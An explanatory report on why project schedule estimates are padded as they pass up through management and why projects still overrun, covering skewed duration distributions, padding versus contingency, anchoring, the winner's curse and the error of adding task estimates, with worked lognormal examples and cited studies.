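# Padded Project Estimates: How They Compound Through Management, Why Projects Still Run Late, and How Forecasts Can Be Corrected

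## What is a schedule estimate, and when is it padded?

A schedule estimate is a prediction of how long a piece of work will take. Managers use estimates to plan projects, quote delivery dates and decide how many people to hire. The people who supply them often include undisclosed extra time, known as padding, and each level of management may add more. Projects planned this way still often finish late. Psychologists have also described a planning fallacy, in which people predict that their own work will go close to the best case even though they know that similar work took longer. An organisation can therefore complain both that its estimates are too long and that its projects overrun them. Part of the confusion arises because people use the word "estimate" for several different numbers.

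### The spread of possible durations

Before work starts, a task has many possible durations, some more likely than others, and they are not spread evenly around the middle. In *How We Predict Time Usage*, a chapter of their book *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) point out that a job predicted to take two hours can take six hours longer but not six hours less. There is no upper limit on how long it can take. Delays can also lead to more delays, because a project that runs late has more time in which something else can go wrong. Their example is the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, which was begun in 1883 and only 15 percent complete by 1926, so it was still unfinished when the civil war came. Good luck does not build up in the same way, since a task that goes fast leaves less time to save. The distribution of possible durations is therefore right-skewed, meaning that its graph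 has a long tail on the right.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, is a common model of this shape. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, validated it for project activity times. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, reports that it describes delays in construction activities better than the triangular and beta curves used in traditional planning. He studied delays beyond the plan, so his evidence supports a lognormal shape for whole durations only indirectly.

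A task might have a lognormal duration with a median of 10 days and a sigma of 0.5. The median means that the task has an even chance of finishing within 10 days. Sigma sets the spread, and at 0.5 about two outcomes in three fall between 6 and 16.5 days. The task has about an 8 percent chance of taking more than 20 days and the same chance of taking less than 5, but doubling the median adds ten days while halving it saves only five.

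Because the distribution is lopsided, its usual summaries have different values. The most likely duration, or mode, is $10 \times e^{-\sigma^2}$, which gives 7.8 days. The mean, or long-run average, is $10 \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which gives 11.3 days. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) uses this formula for the mean in building work. A percentile such as the P80, the duration the task has an 80 percent chance of not exceeding, is $10 \times e^{z\sigma}$, where $z$ is 0.84 for the P80 and 1.28 for the P90.

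| Value | Days | Chance of finishing within it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (most likely) | 7.8 | 31% |
| Median (P50) | 10.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 11.3 | 60% |
| P80 | 15.2 | 80% |
| P90 | 19.0 | 90% |

The first row surprises most people. The single most likely duration is one that the task will exceed more than two times in three.

The effect does not depend on the lognormal formula. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, imagines a one-week project that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, but the mean is about 1.17 weeks. His pet theory is that developers estimate the median quite well but misjudge the mean.

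### Which number is "the estimate"?

Any value in the table could be an honest answer to "how long will it take?", depending on what the person asking wants to do with it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a distribution of 1,000 drives to work, whose mode is 30 minutes, median 37 and mean about 40. A prediction of 30 minutes every day is within five minutes of the actual time on 36 percent of days, against 30 percent for the median and 27 percent for the mean. But its misses are sometimes large, and the median gives the smallest average error, nine minutes against eleven for the mode. The mean is the figure to use for adding up many trips. A driver who must not be late should allow 55 minutes, the P90.

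People rarely say which value they mean by an estimate. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 423 software developers in Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate four programming tasks, then asked what they had meant by their figures. They estimated effort, in hours of work, whereas a schedule estimates duration, the days from start to finish, but the ambiguity is the same. Some 37 percent had meant the hours needed if they met no major problems, 27 percent the most likely number, 5 percent the median and 9 percent a number they were unlikely to exceed. The other 22 percent could not say, or meant something else. The answers varied about as much within a single company. The developers chose these descriptions after estimating, so some may have been guessing at what they had meant, which Jørgensen notes would make the problem worse.

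He also asked 42 software companies to estimate two systems and to give the probability that the work would exceed each estimate. For the simple system, 28 percent of the companies gave an estimate that they thought they had more than an 80 percent chance of exceeding. For the complex system, 36 percent did. More companies therefore used "estimate" to mean something close to the best case when the work was harder. Only six of the 42 companies explained in their documents what their estimate meant. *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, by Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, reviewed textbooks and research papers and found that they frequently use "effort estimate" without defining it.

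For the 10-day task, four people who agree completely about the work could therefore answer "6 days", "8 days", "10 days" and "19 days". The first is picturing the work going smoothly, which has about a 15 percent chance of happening, and the last wants to be safe. A manager hearing these answers will probably conclude that the four disagree.

### Estimate, target and commitment

An estimate is a prediction, a target is what somebody wants, and a commitment is what somebody promises. All three are often expressed as a number of days, so they are easy to confuse.

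Jørgensen (2005), in *Practical Guidelines for Expert-Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, proposed a vocabulary that distinguishes them. A PX estimate is the effort that the estimator believes the work has an X percent chance of not exceeding, and its only goal is accuracy. Planned effort is the figure that goes into the project plan, and a project leader may reasonably choose it for other reasons. Two leaders with the same view of the 10-day task can therefore plan differently. One, anxious not to overrun, plans at the P80, which is 15.2 days. The other thinks that a tight plan makes people work efficiently and plans at the P30, which is 7.7 days.

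Effort-to-win, Jørgensen's remaining term, is the effort that a client or market will accept, for instance in a round of bidding. It starts as a target set from outside and becomes a commitment when the winning bidder signs. Suppose the client will pay for only 7 days of work on the 10-day task. The task has about a 24 percent chance of being finished in 7 days, so the bidder can see that the job will probably cost more than the price covers, and may still want it for other reasons. A bidder who lets the client's figure influence the estimate can no longer see this from the estimate.

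An estimate can stop being a prediction within minutes. *Buying time in software development* (Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2021) describes estimation sessions that one of the researchers observed at a Brazilian software company. In one session the figures came to nine days: five for programming and four for two rounds of testing. The team leader, who had to face the customer, doubted aloud that he could defend nine days. The tester then cut each round from two days to one and a half, and the leader settled on eight, although nobody had mentioned any new fact about the testing. The estimate had become the largest number that the leader felt able to argue for. Customers could also treat an estimate as firmer than a prediction. The same leader told the researchers that if he said "around fifteen days", his customer would assume exactly fifteen.

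### Padding and contingency

Matsubara and colleagues define padding as an increase beyond what the estimator believes the task needs. This report counts an increase as padding only if the estimator also does not disclose it. One developer told the researchers about quoting three days for a task that seemed likely to take one, and believed that every developer did something similar without talking about it.

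That developer added the extra days to correct for personal optimism, after earlier low estimates had caused trouble. The padded figure may well have been the better forecast. Whether an estimate is padded depends on what the estimator believes and conceals, so a padded estimate can be more accurate than an unpadded one. The professionals in the study padded to protect themselves against risks, to finish other tasks for which they had been unable to request enough time, and to repair defects or test more thoroughly.

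Contingency is time that a planner openly sets aside for uncertainty and shows as a separate item. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes it from padding in its scheduling guide. In *Estimating Durations*, GAO tells planners to estimate each activity under normal conditions, without padding, and to enter any margin for risk as a separate activity. *Schedule Contingency* describes the contingency as the gap between the planned finish and the committed finish. To size it, planners simulate the schedule many times, choose a level of certainty such as 80 percent, and subtract the planned finish date from the date by which that share of the simulations finish.

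For the 10-day task, a planner might enter 8 days of work, roughly the most likely duration, followed by 7 days of contingency, and promise day 15. If the work takes 11 days, everyone can see that it has used 3 of the 7 contingency days. If the planner instead enters a single 15-day task, the promised date and the planned protection are the same, but on day 11 nobody else can tell whether the work is early, late or on course.

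For the same reason, a P90 figure given as a P90 is not padding. Suppose a developer says "I am 90 percent sure of finishing within 19 days". The manager knows this is a cautious figure and can ask for the median, say 10 days, plan around it and hold the other 9 days in reserve. Jørgensen says in *The world is probabilistic and skewed* that a single number is fine as long as its giver says where on the distribution it lies. The developer may have judged the 90 percent badly, but nothing is hidden. If instead the manager asks for the most likely duration and the developer, believing it to be about 8 days, answers "19 days", about 11 of those days are padding.

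Someone who says "19 days" without ever having thought about which value to give falls between these cases. About one developer in eleven in Jørgensen's survey meant a figure of this cautious kind. They may not have intended to conceal anything, but a manager who takes their number for a median will be wrong by as much as if they had. Padding is therefore hard to measure from outside, because comparing estimates with results cannot separate deliberate padding from loose vocabulary. Isegoria's *Critical Chain 2* (2007), a blog post on the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt, describes how one worker's estimates might change over a career. The young hotshot gives the mode, moves nearer the median after a few missed dates, and adds plenty of safety as a veteran.

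### Baselines and overruns

An overrun is the actual duration minus the estimate used as the baseline, usually expressed as a percentage of that baseline. If the 10-day task takes 14 days, it has overrun the mode by 80 percent, the median by 40 percent and the mean by 24 percent, but it has finished 8 percent earlier than the P80.

Even a perfect forecaster will overrun on some of these baselines. Someone who always states the true mode of tasks like this one will overrun on 69 percent of them, and the average overrun across all of them will be about 45 percent. With the true median as the baseline, half the tasks overrun and the average is still 13 percent, because late tasks miss by more than early ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which overestimates were as common as underestimates and the median overrun was around zero, but the mean overrun was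 107 percent, so either figure alone would misrepresent how those teams estimate.

Jørgensen recommends judging estimators by comparing actual effort with the P50 estimate, not with the plan or the client's price. Official project records often use the plan instead. GAO's *Baseline and Current Schedules* describes the baseline as the original plan that all parties approved, which represents their commitments. The baseline may therefore already include contingency, which would make the recorded overrun smaller than the estimators' error.

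Managers can also replace the baseline mid-project. If they approve a new 15-day plan for the 10-day task on day 9, a finish on day 14 is recorded as a day early. According to GAO's *The Change Process*, rebaselining normally eliminates past variances. GAO accepts it when the old plan is so unrealistic that the accumulated lateness obscures new problems, but says it should be rare. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau required a team of senior managers to approve every change to its master schedule, even corrections of known errors, and kept the baseline to measure progress against.

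Forecasters can take an inside view, basing the prediction on the details of the plan, or an outside view, starting from how similar projects turned out. Jørgensen describes a software team that added up its activities and estimated about 17,000 work hours, 20,000 at most. The team leader then asked an experienced colleague about similar projects, and the colleague recalled that they had taken at least 40,000.

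## How does padding grow as an estimate passes up through management?

The best-known account of how padding accumulates comes from Goldratt's (1997) novel *Critical chain*. In it, a business professor asks his students to find out how much safety people put into their estimates. Safety here means all the time beyond the median, including both hidden padding and caution that people would admit to. Most of the students come back without an answer. The professor explains that people believe their estimates are realistic, so the students should have asked how likely people are to finish within them. One group did ask this, in a questionnaire, and nearly everyone put the chance above 80 percent.

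### Goldratt's three sources of safety

The class identifies three sources of safety, or padding, in estimates. First, estimators remember the times when things went wrong, so they give a figure near the far end of the distribution. Second, each level of management adds a margin. One student sums this up as "five plus five equals thirteen", because when two people each ask for five days, their boss reports thirteen. Third, staff raise their figures in anticipation of cuts. Senior managers often dislike the total and demand, say, 20 percent off, so everyone at this student's company adds 25 percent beforehand. The professor concludes that safety must make up most of the estimated time.

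O'Reilly's *The Critical Chain Approach*, a later extract from an operations management textbook, puts the original estimate at 80 to 90 percent confidence, each management level's addition at 10 to 20 percent, and the expected cut at 20 to 25 percent. *Why “Well-Padded” Projects Continue to Be Late* (2024) still attributes padded schedules to the same combination of individual padding, supervisors' additions and management cuts.

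These percentages are illustrations. Goldratt made up the class and its questionnaire, and the textbook qualifies its 10 to 20 percent with "perhaps". One of Goldratt's figures also looks too high for ordinary work. His fictional professor says that an 80 percent chance of finishing implies about 200 percent safety, which would put the P80 at three times the median. For the 10-day task in the previous section, the P80 is 15.2 days, only 52 percent above the median. It would reach 30 days only if sigma were about 1.3, and a third of such tasks would then take less than 2.7 days or more than 37. Some research work may be that unpredictable, but few managers would recognise it in a routine job.

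On the questionnaire, nearly every student who claimed a better than 80 percent chance of finishing on time added that it held only if nobody else delayed them and they did not have too many other things to do. On most projects one of those conditions fails, so their real chance was lower than they said, and the professor overestimated the safety in their estimates.

### How the additions multiply

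Goldratt's account translates into a formula. Let $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k$ be the margins that $k$ levels of management add, and let $c$ be the cut that everyone expects from the top. If the estimator starts by giving a P90, the figure that reaches senior management is

$$\text{figure quoted} = \frac{P90 \times (1+m_1)(1+m_2)\cdots(1+m_k)}{1-c}$$

Dividing by $1-c$ offsets the expected cut. Someone who expects to lose 20 percent has to ask for 25 percent more than they need, because $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the student's figures in the novel match this exactly. In general, a cut of $c$ requires an increase of $c/(1-c)$, which rises faster than the cut. An expected cut of 30 percent requires asking for 43 percent more, and an expected cut of half requires asking for double.

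Suppose a team leader and a department head each add 15 percent to the estimate for the 10-day task, and everyone expects the director to cut 20 percent.

| Step | Days | Chance of finishing within it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's median | 10.0 | 50% |
| P90, which the estimator gives | 19.0 | 90% |
| Team leader adds 15% | 21.8 | 94% |
| Department head adds 15% | 25.1 | 97% |
| Department head raises it for the expected cut | 31.4 | 99% |
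| Director cuts 20% | 25.1 | 97% |

The director's cut of more than six days removed only padding that the department head had added in expectation of it. Of the remaining 25.1 days, 15.1 are beyond the median, so in this example the professor is right that safety makes up most of the estimate.

The two managers' margins add about six days but raise the chance of finishing in time by only seven percentage points, because the estimator had already covered nine outcomes in ten. The team leader is adding a margin for risks that the estimate already includes. She cannot easily avoid this unless the estimator tells her that 19 days is a P90. Because the margins multiply, estimates grow more in organisations with more levels of management. Five levels adding 15 percent each would double the figure.

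Expected cuts can also escalate. Suppose the director finds out about the extra 25 percent and still wants a real saving of 20 percent. A 36 percent cut would achieve that once, but when the staff learn to expect it, they ask for 56 percent more, and the director then needs to cut nearly half. As long as the staff guess each cut correctly, the final plan stays the same, while the opening figure moves further from what anyone believes the work will take. If they guess wrong, their error ends up in the plan. For example, if the director unexpectedly cut nothing from the 31.4 days, the plan would allow three times the task's median duration.

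Pinto (1999), in *Some constraints on the theory of constraints*, writes that padding of up to 200 percent is common and that top management knows about it, which is why managers so often cut estimates. He also repeats the consultant Bob Graham's saying that if managers do not take people's estimates seriously, people will stop giving them serious ones. Pinto bases this on professional experience and does not count how many projects work this way.

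### Why a manager cannot work backwards

Even if the director in the example knows that staff pad, she can't tell what number to divide 31.4 by to get back to 10, because very different beliefs about the work can produce the same figure. The table shows four such beliefs, assuming that sigma is 0.5 in every case.

| How the 31.4 days came about | Median | Chance of finishing after a 20% cut, in 25.1 days |
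|---|---|---|
| P90, two margins of 15%, raised for the cut | 10.0 | 97% |
| P90, nothing added | 16.5 | 80% |
| Median, raised for the cut | 25.1 | 50% |
| Median, nothing added | 31.4 | 33% |

Even a director who knew roughly how the estimate had been padded could not recover the original 10-day median. If she knew that the estimator gave something between a P80 and a P90, that two levels each added 10 to 20 percent, and that everyone prepared for a cut of 20 to 25 percent, the median could still be anywhere from 8.6 to 13.6 days. Asking around may not settle it, because nobody in the chain has all the numbers. The estimator knows the 10 but may not know what the managers added, and the department head knows the last two additions but has never heard the 10. Records of past projects would help if people finished early whenever they had time to spare, but often they do not.

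After a uniform cut, the team that padded most has a 97 percent chance of meeting its reduced date, while the team that gave its honest median has a 33 percent chance, as the last column of the table shows. The same happens on a smaller scale to somebody who gives an honest 10 days for the 10-day task, because the cut leaves 8 days and about a 33 percent chance of finishing on time. The director is likely to see one team that delivers and another that misses its dates, and unless she asks how each arrived at its estimate, she will probably trust the wrong one. The candid team then has good reason to answer "19 days" next time. An across-the-board cut is fair only if everyone has padded by the same proportion, and it hurts people who have not padded at all the most.

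### Doubling and other rules of thumb

Some managers raise estimates by a fixed multiplier. In *Magic numbers of project management*, Berkun collected examples from people who run projects. He heard doubling most often, as a joke in some places and seriously in others. Adding 20 percent was also common, and some managers kept a secret multiplier for each engineer. When he asked people why they used a particular number, they usually said they always had.

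One of his readers had worked with a researcher whose thesis adviser multiplied all his time projections by two pi. Another gave a rule, which programmers like to attribute to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, of adding one to the estimate and moving to the next larger unit, so that one hour becomes two days and three weeks become four months. With eight-hour working days, the rule multiplies one hour by sixteen but three weeks by only about six. It also gives different answers for the same duration, since "five days" becomes six weeks and "one week" becomes two months.

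A fixed multiplier works only if the estimate it multiplies always means the same thing. The previous section described four people who agreed completely about the 10-day task but gave estimates of 6, 8, 10 and 19 days. Doubling these gives 12, 16, 20 and 38 days, and the chances of finishing within those times are 64, 83, 92 and more than 99 percent. Doubling is a moderate correction for the first person's estimate and far too large for the last. A fixed multiplier also assumes that every task overruns by about the same proportion. Berkun objects that a risky project might need a factor of five and a simple one no factor.

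The other assumption is that estimators will not react. One commenter's project manager told him that she doubled all his estimates. He answered that he knew and always halved them before handing them over. The two corrections cancelled, much as the cut and the 25 percent increase do in Goldratt's story. If either person had stopped without telling the other, the schedule would have been wrong by a factor of two.

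Some multipliers are based on evidence. Another commenter's team recorded its hours in detail and found that a developer did about four hours of focused work in an eight-hour day, regardless of what people promised at the start. For that team, doubling an estimate converted hours of effort into hours at work without adding padding. The commenter wondered whether the figure was self-fulfilling, which is a fair concern because people who plan for four hours may stop at four. Berkun advises comparing estimates with results after each project and discussing the differences, and he doesn't consider a multiplier magic if it comes from such a review.

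### What people do in real estimation sessions

Matsubara and colleagues came close to watching padding accumulate. One researcher spent half-days at the Brazilian software company for 38 days in early 2020, sitting in on four estimation sessions and many daily meetings. The team then interviewed 12 people, eight at that company and the others at four more companies in Brazil and Canada.

They found that developers padded their own figures and that team leaders padded the team's figure again before giving it to the customer. One leader added a day or two to small tasks and up to five days to large ones, and added more when he knew the estimator was optimistic. He also avoided round numbers because customers suspected they were padded, so a 15-day estimate might go out as 17. That adds 13 percent, which is within the textbook's range. But adding a day to a two-day task would add 50 percent,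 so a fixed percentage per level doesn't describe these leaders' padding well.

Leaders also kept the extra time to themselves. A developer who estimated five days got five days, even if the customer had heard a larger number. Leaders said that developers should answer for their own estimates and that a generous figure might slow them down. In Goldratt's story, the added time ends up inside the tasks, where the people doing the work can use it. At this company, part of the padding was closer to a private reserve that the leader controlled.

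The formula also leaves out tasks that got no padding. Leaders could not add any when the job was urgent, when the company's directors had already promised a date, or when a customer with technical knowledge thought the work looked easy. The extra time these tasks needed had to come from other work. One leader had promised a customer a feature in 30 working days and was counting on the padding in other tasks to finish it. An analyst at another company described a contract for four features of which the team delivered three, with the fourth hidden in the estimate for the next project. Trimming a padded estimate is therefore risky, because another task may need the time.

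Estimators also gave way under pressure, as the tester did when the leader doubted he could defend nine days. The same leader said he refused estimates with too much padding unless somebody could explain them. He could judge an estimate better than the director in the example, because a senior developer and the team manager, who understood the work, gave him a rough estimate of each task before the session. A manager three levels up would rarely have such a second opinion.

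The team members who heard the results agreed with them, and one manager asked the researchers to present the findings on padding to a new team leader as training. But most of the evidence comes from one company, and all five companies used agile or partly agile methods, which plan work in short cycles. The study shows that people pad and cut estimates in these ways, but it did not measure how much padding a typical estimate contained.

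Magazinius and Feldt, in *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, asked how common such behaviour is. They had 48 practitioners from eight companies rate how often they had seen evidence of 17 behaviours, from 1 for never to 5 for always. These are some of the averages:

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Managers expect the first estimate to match the final result | 3.7 |
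| People raise estimates so as not to overspend | 3.2 |
| Managers order estimates that are too low | 3.0 |
| People raise or lower estimates before negotiations | 2.8 |
| People hide small projects or features in estimates for larger ones | 2.5 |
| People lower estimates to sell an idea | 2.5 |
| People raise estimates to keep a sustainable pace | 2.3 |
| People raise estimates to keep their staff | 1.7 |

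Respondents noticed estimates being raised about as often as they noticed them being lowered. That fits Goldratt's picture of staff who add and managers who subtract, although some of the lowering was done by people who wanted their own idea approved. The ratings measure how often respondents noticed a behaviour, not how many days it added. Well over half the answers came from a single contractor, where only 17 percent of the people on the mailing list replied, and the researchers warn against generalising beyond the eight companies.

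They also interviewed a manager at each of three companies. At the first, overspending could badly damage a career while underspending did little harm, so project managers padded what they thought was the most likely cost. If the padding turned out too large, they spent the rest on refinements nobody had asked for. Senior managers there sometimes pressed for lower figures. The manager at the third company said that deliberately raised estimates often turned out to be realistic, perhaps because the first estimates had been optimistic. This conflicts with Goldratt's assumption that the original estimate is already very cautious. If the original is closer to the best case, the margins added to it may make it more realistic.

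Neither study followed one estimate up through several levels and recorded what each person added, so the claim that the additions multiply is still an inference from evidence that each addition occurs.

### How much do people pad when it pays?

Deliberate padding is hard to measure from outside, so *Hidden inefficiency* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2022) measured it in a laboratory. The idea came from Matej Lorko's work as a project manager. According to Macquarie University's *About time*, he noticed that outside contractors were usually on time while in-house teams were habitually late, and he suspected that the contractors were inflating their estimates.

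In each of three rounds, the 198 participants estimated how long they would take to find every letter S among the 5s in five tables of 100 cells, then did the task. Some rounds paid only for an accurate estimate, so participants could gain by giving a long estimate and then waiting to match it. Other rounds paid for both accuracy and speed, so a long estimate cost them money. The same participants' estimates were about 51 seconds higher when only accuracy paid, for a task that took them between five and six and a half minutes on average. One participant explained that he expected to need about six minutes, so he estimated eight.

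The 51 seconds are a measured difference between two ways of paying people, and probably understate the padding, since the researchers saw signs of some inflation under both. The experiment was also very different from a construction project, because each participant estimated a few minutes of clerical work and had no manager to add a margin or demand a cut. People in a comparison group, who received a flat fee whatever they estimated, gave even higher figures on average in every round but spent less time thinking about them, so high estimates can come from indifference as well as calculation.

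### Numbers that pull estimates down

Goldratt's formula starts from the estimator's belief, but a number from a client or manager can change that belief before anyone adds a margin. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a figure they have just seen, even if they know it is irrelevant.

Researchers tested this by giving groups of software professionals the same task and telling one group that the client expected it to take about 800 hours, another 40 hours and a third only 4 hours. All three were told to disregard the client's figure. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours, compared with 160 in a group that was told nothing about the client. The 40-hour expectation lowered the median by more than a third, well beyond the 20 percent cut that Goldratt's directors demand. The 4-hour expectation lowered it even more, although it was unrealistically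 low.

In a second experiment, described in slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, participants received the same warning in firmer terms. They were told that the client knew very little about the work and that his figure should not influence them. The average estimate was 99 hours when the client expected 50, 555 when he expected 1,000, and 456 when participants saw no client expectation. Most participants said the figure had not affected them at all. One explanation of anchoring is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it only until it seems reasonable, so they stop too early. Another is that a low number makes people think of a simple version of the job. Wording can have a similar effect. Professionals gave much lower estimates for a task described as a minor extension than for the same work described as new functionality.

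Anchoring seems to be weaker outside the laboratory. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviews a field experiment by Jørgensen and Grimstad, who paid 46 outsourcing companies in various countries to estimate the same five projects. Misleading information affected the estimates less than in laboratory studies. The strongest effect came from telling companies that the work should finish three weeks after it started. These companies estimated less effort, although a short deadline normally increases effort because a larger team spends more time coordinating.

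One case suggests how much damage an early figure can do. When a Norwegian public agency invited bids for a software project, it announced an initial budget of €25 million, and most bids came in close to that. The project had cost about €80 million by the time the agency cancelled it. This case does not prove that the announcement caused the low bids, since the bidders may have been quoting what the client could afford.

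An anchored estimator does not know that her figure has moved, unlike one who pads or gives in to pressure. Nobody can ask her for the unanchored number, and generous margins may not make up for the difference. Suppose a low expectation shrinks her idea of the 10-day task to 6.25 days, the same proportion as with the 40-hour client, and the rest of the earlier example stays the same. The plan is then 15.7 days, with an 82 percent chance of success instead of 97 percent. With the shrinkage that the 4-hour client produced, the plan is 9.4 days and the chance is 45 percent. The task is then more likely than not to be late, even though the estimator gave what she thought was a P90 and two managers added to it. This is only an illustration, because it applies proportions from an experiment on hours of effort to days. The experiments also used clients' figures, and a manager's target may have a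 stronger effect because the estimator has reasons to please her manager.

### The winner's curse and strategic misrepresentation

Competitive bidding produces low estimates even if no bidder is biased. Suppose several firms estimate the 10-day task honestly, and their figures scatter around 10 days, with about two-thirds between 7.4 and 13.5. If the client takes the lowest bid, it will typically be about 7.1 days with five bidders and 6.4 with ten. The client has unintentionally chosen the firm that underestimated most. Economists call this the winner's curse, because winning is a sign that the firm bid too low. A bidder that understands this has an honest reason to add a reserve, and to make it larger when there are more competitors.

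Matsubara and colleagues repeat the story of a software company whose manager said it won contracts only when it had been too optimistic about how long the work would take. Other Simula slides provide broader evidence. According to them, in-house software projects, where no client chooses among bidders, have no effort overruns on average, and clients who choose a bid near the average price see much lower cost overruns. This suggests that some of the apparent optimism in contractors' estimates comes from how clients choose among bids. Lorko had the opposite impression, that in-house teams were late and contractors punctual. Both could be true, because he was describing delivery dates at the places he had worked, while the slides cover effort across many projects.

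Some people deliberately understate time or cost to win approval or a contract, which is called strategic misrepresentation. Lorko and colleagues, who also apply the term to deliberate overstatement, describe bidders who underbid to win a contract and hope to recover their losses later through contract amendments. Magazinius and Feldt cite Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large public projects, and his colleagues. They found that estimates for public works had not become more accurate as estimating techniques improved, so they concluded that something other than technique must be keeping the estimates low, and they pointed to lying.

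The argument works by elimination, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Better techniques would not stop an announced budget from anchoring estimates or clients from choosing the lowest bid, and both would keep estimates low without anyone lying. A 7-day contract for the 10-day task looks the same whether it came from lying, anchoring or the client's choice of the lowest bid. Telling these apart takes evidence of what the bidder believed, such as internal estimates or testimony from people involved.

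The second of the three companies in Magazinius and Feldt's interviews was a contractor whose customers regularly challenged it to build a product for less. It raised its opening estimates in response, as Goldratt's account predicts, but its project manager said that the bargaining often left projects underestimated anyway. The manager also believed that experienced project managers accepted figures they knew to be too low because they could move the extra cost onto other projects. When a customer asked at the end why the work had cost so much, the answer was "Otherwise it would not have been accepted."

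## What happens when task estimates are added together?

Adding up task estimates can distort a schedule even when nobody has padded or cut them. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, each with the same distribution as the 10-day task. Each task starts as soon as the previous one ends, and a delay in one makes delays in the others no more or less likely. The table shows the total if every estimator gives the same kind of figure.

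| Figure given for each task | Days per task | Sum of ten | Chance that the chain finishes within the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (most likely) | 7.8 | 78 | 2% |
| Median (P50) | 10.0 | 100 | 25% |
| Mean | 11.3 | 113 | 53% |
| P80 | 15.2 | 152 | 97% |
| P90 | 19.0 | 190 | 99.9% |

If ten task estimates each have a 50% chance of being enough, their total has a three-in-four chance of being too short. Ten P90 estimates, each with a 90% chance of being enough, add up to 190 days, but the P90 of the whole chain is only about 138 days. The three-in-four chance and the 138-day figure come from treating the total as lognormal with the correct mean and variance, an approximation that *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) also uses for projects.

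### Why only averages add

If a company ran the ten-task project a thousand times, the total days worked would be the same whether it added them up by project or by task. The average project length therefore equals the sum of the average task lengths:

$$E[X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_n] = E[X_1] + E[X_2] + \cdots + E[X_n]$$

The mean duration of a chain of tasks is the sum of the tasks' mean durations, whatever the shape of the distributions and even if the tasks affect each other. This doesn't generally hold for modes, medians or other percentiles, because their values for the whole chain depend on how often good and bad results coincide.

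Bernhardsson's imaginary project is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, so it exceeds its one-week median one time in three. Two such projects in a row have nine equally likely totals: 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. Five of the nine are longer than the two weeks that the medians add up to. If either project takes two weeks, the total runs over, because the other can save at most half a week.

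Adding high percentiles gives an estimate that is too high. The chain would take 190 days only if the tasks averaged 19 days each, which requires bad luck on nearly all of them. Usually some tasks go well and offset others. If the tasks are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the chain is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times that of one task. A single task's P90 is 7.7 days above its mean. Multiplying this by 3.2 gives a margin of about 24 days for the chain, close to the actual 25. Adding the P90s multiplies it by ten, which gives a margin of 77 days.

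This 190-day plan is 52 days longer than a 90 percent chance of finishing on time requires, even though nobody padded it. If a director cut it by 20 percent, the chain of tasks would still have a 97 percent chance of finishing in time. The same cut to a plan built by adding the tasks' medians would leave about a 2 percent chance.

Longer chains make both errors worse. With 30 tasks, a schedule built from medians overruns nearly nine times in ten.

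Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future*, show the effect with their drives to work, which most often took 30 minutes but averaged 40. Over 200 drives, the most likely times add up to 6,000 minutes, the medians to 7,400 and the means to 8,000. In 1,000 simulations of a year of driving, even the fastest year took far longer than 6,000 minutes.

They also describe a software project with 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. The project still took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15 percent, because the tasks that ran over missed their estimates by more on average.

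### What professionals add up

For *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, Jørgensen paid 44 software companies in Europe and Asia for estimates and examined how they reached their totals. Thirty-two added up single figures, which they either left unexplained or described as something like "most likely effort". Six used three-point estimates, which give a low, a middle and a high value for each task, but four of these added up the lows, the middles and the highs separately. Only two companies calculated means and added those. Another five used formulas that estimate the whole system at once. Three of the 44 added a contingency, which could have made up for the shortfall, but a company that does not know the difference between its modes and its means cannot know how much to add.

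To see how much this matters, Jørgensen compared actual with estimated effort in two sets of records, chosen because he had the data. He treated the estimates as most likely values, though he cannot be sure that every estimator meant them that way. The average ratio of actual to estimated effort was 1.42 across 42 small and medium-sized software projects, and 1.16 across 440 small tasks, apparently from the project with 443. Companies that add up accurate most likely values should therefore expect overruns of about 42 percent for projects like these and 16 percent for tasks like these. The equivalent figure for the 10-day task is 45 percent.

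Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call the mistake the summation fallacy and report four studies of it. In two of them, professionals with estimation experience gave totals that were inconsistent with their estimates for the individual tasks. The third traced the inconsistency to how people combined the figures, which led them to overestimate in some cases, underestimate in others, and give ranges that were far too wide. The fourth suggested that people make the same mistake with uncertain quantities other than time.

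Each task in the ten-task chain has a P10 of 5.3 days and a P90 of 19.0. Adding these up gives a range of 53 to 190 days, which is too wide. The chain's P10 is 90 days and its P90 is 138, a range about a third as wide. People's ranges for single tasks tend to be too narrow, so in practice the two errors may partly cancel.

Many planners rely on PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a method that estimates the mean of each task before adding:

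$$\text{mean} \approx \frac{\text{minimum} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{maximum}}{6}$$

The formula works if the minimum and maximum are extreme enough. For the 10-day task, the P1 and P99 are 3.1 and 32.0 days, and the formula gives 11.0, close to the true mean of 11.3. But Jørgensen notes that planners may ask for a P10 and a P90 instead, and the formula then gives only 9.2 days. A chain planned this way would get 92 days, less than the sum of the medians, even if every estimator had judged the range perfectly.

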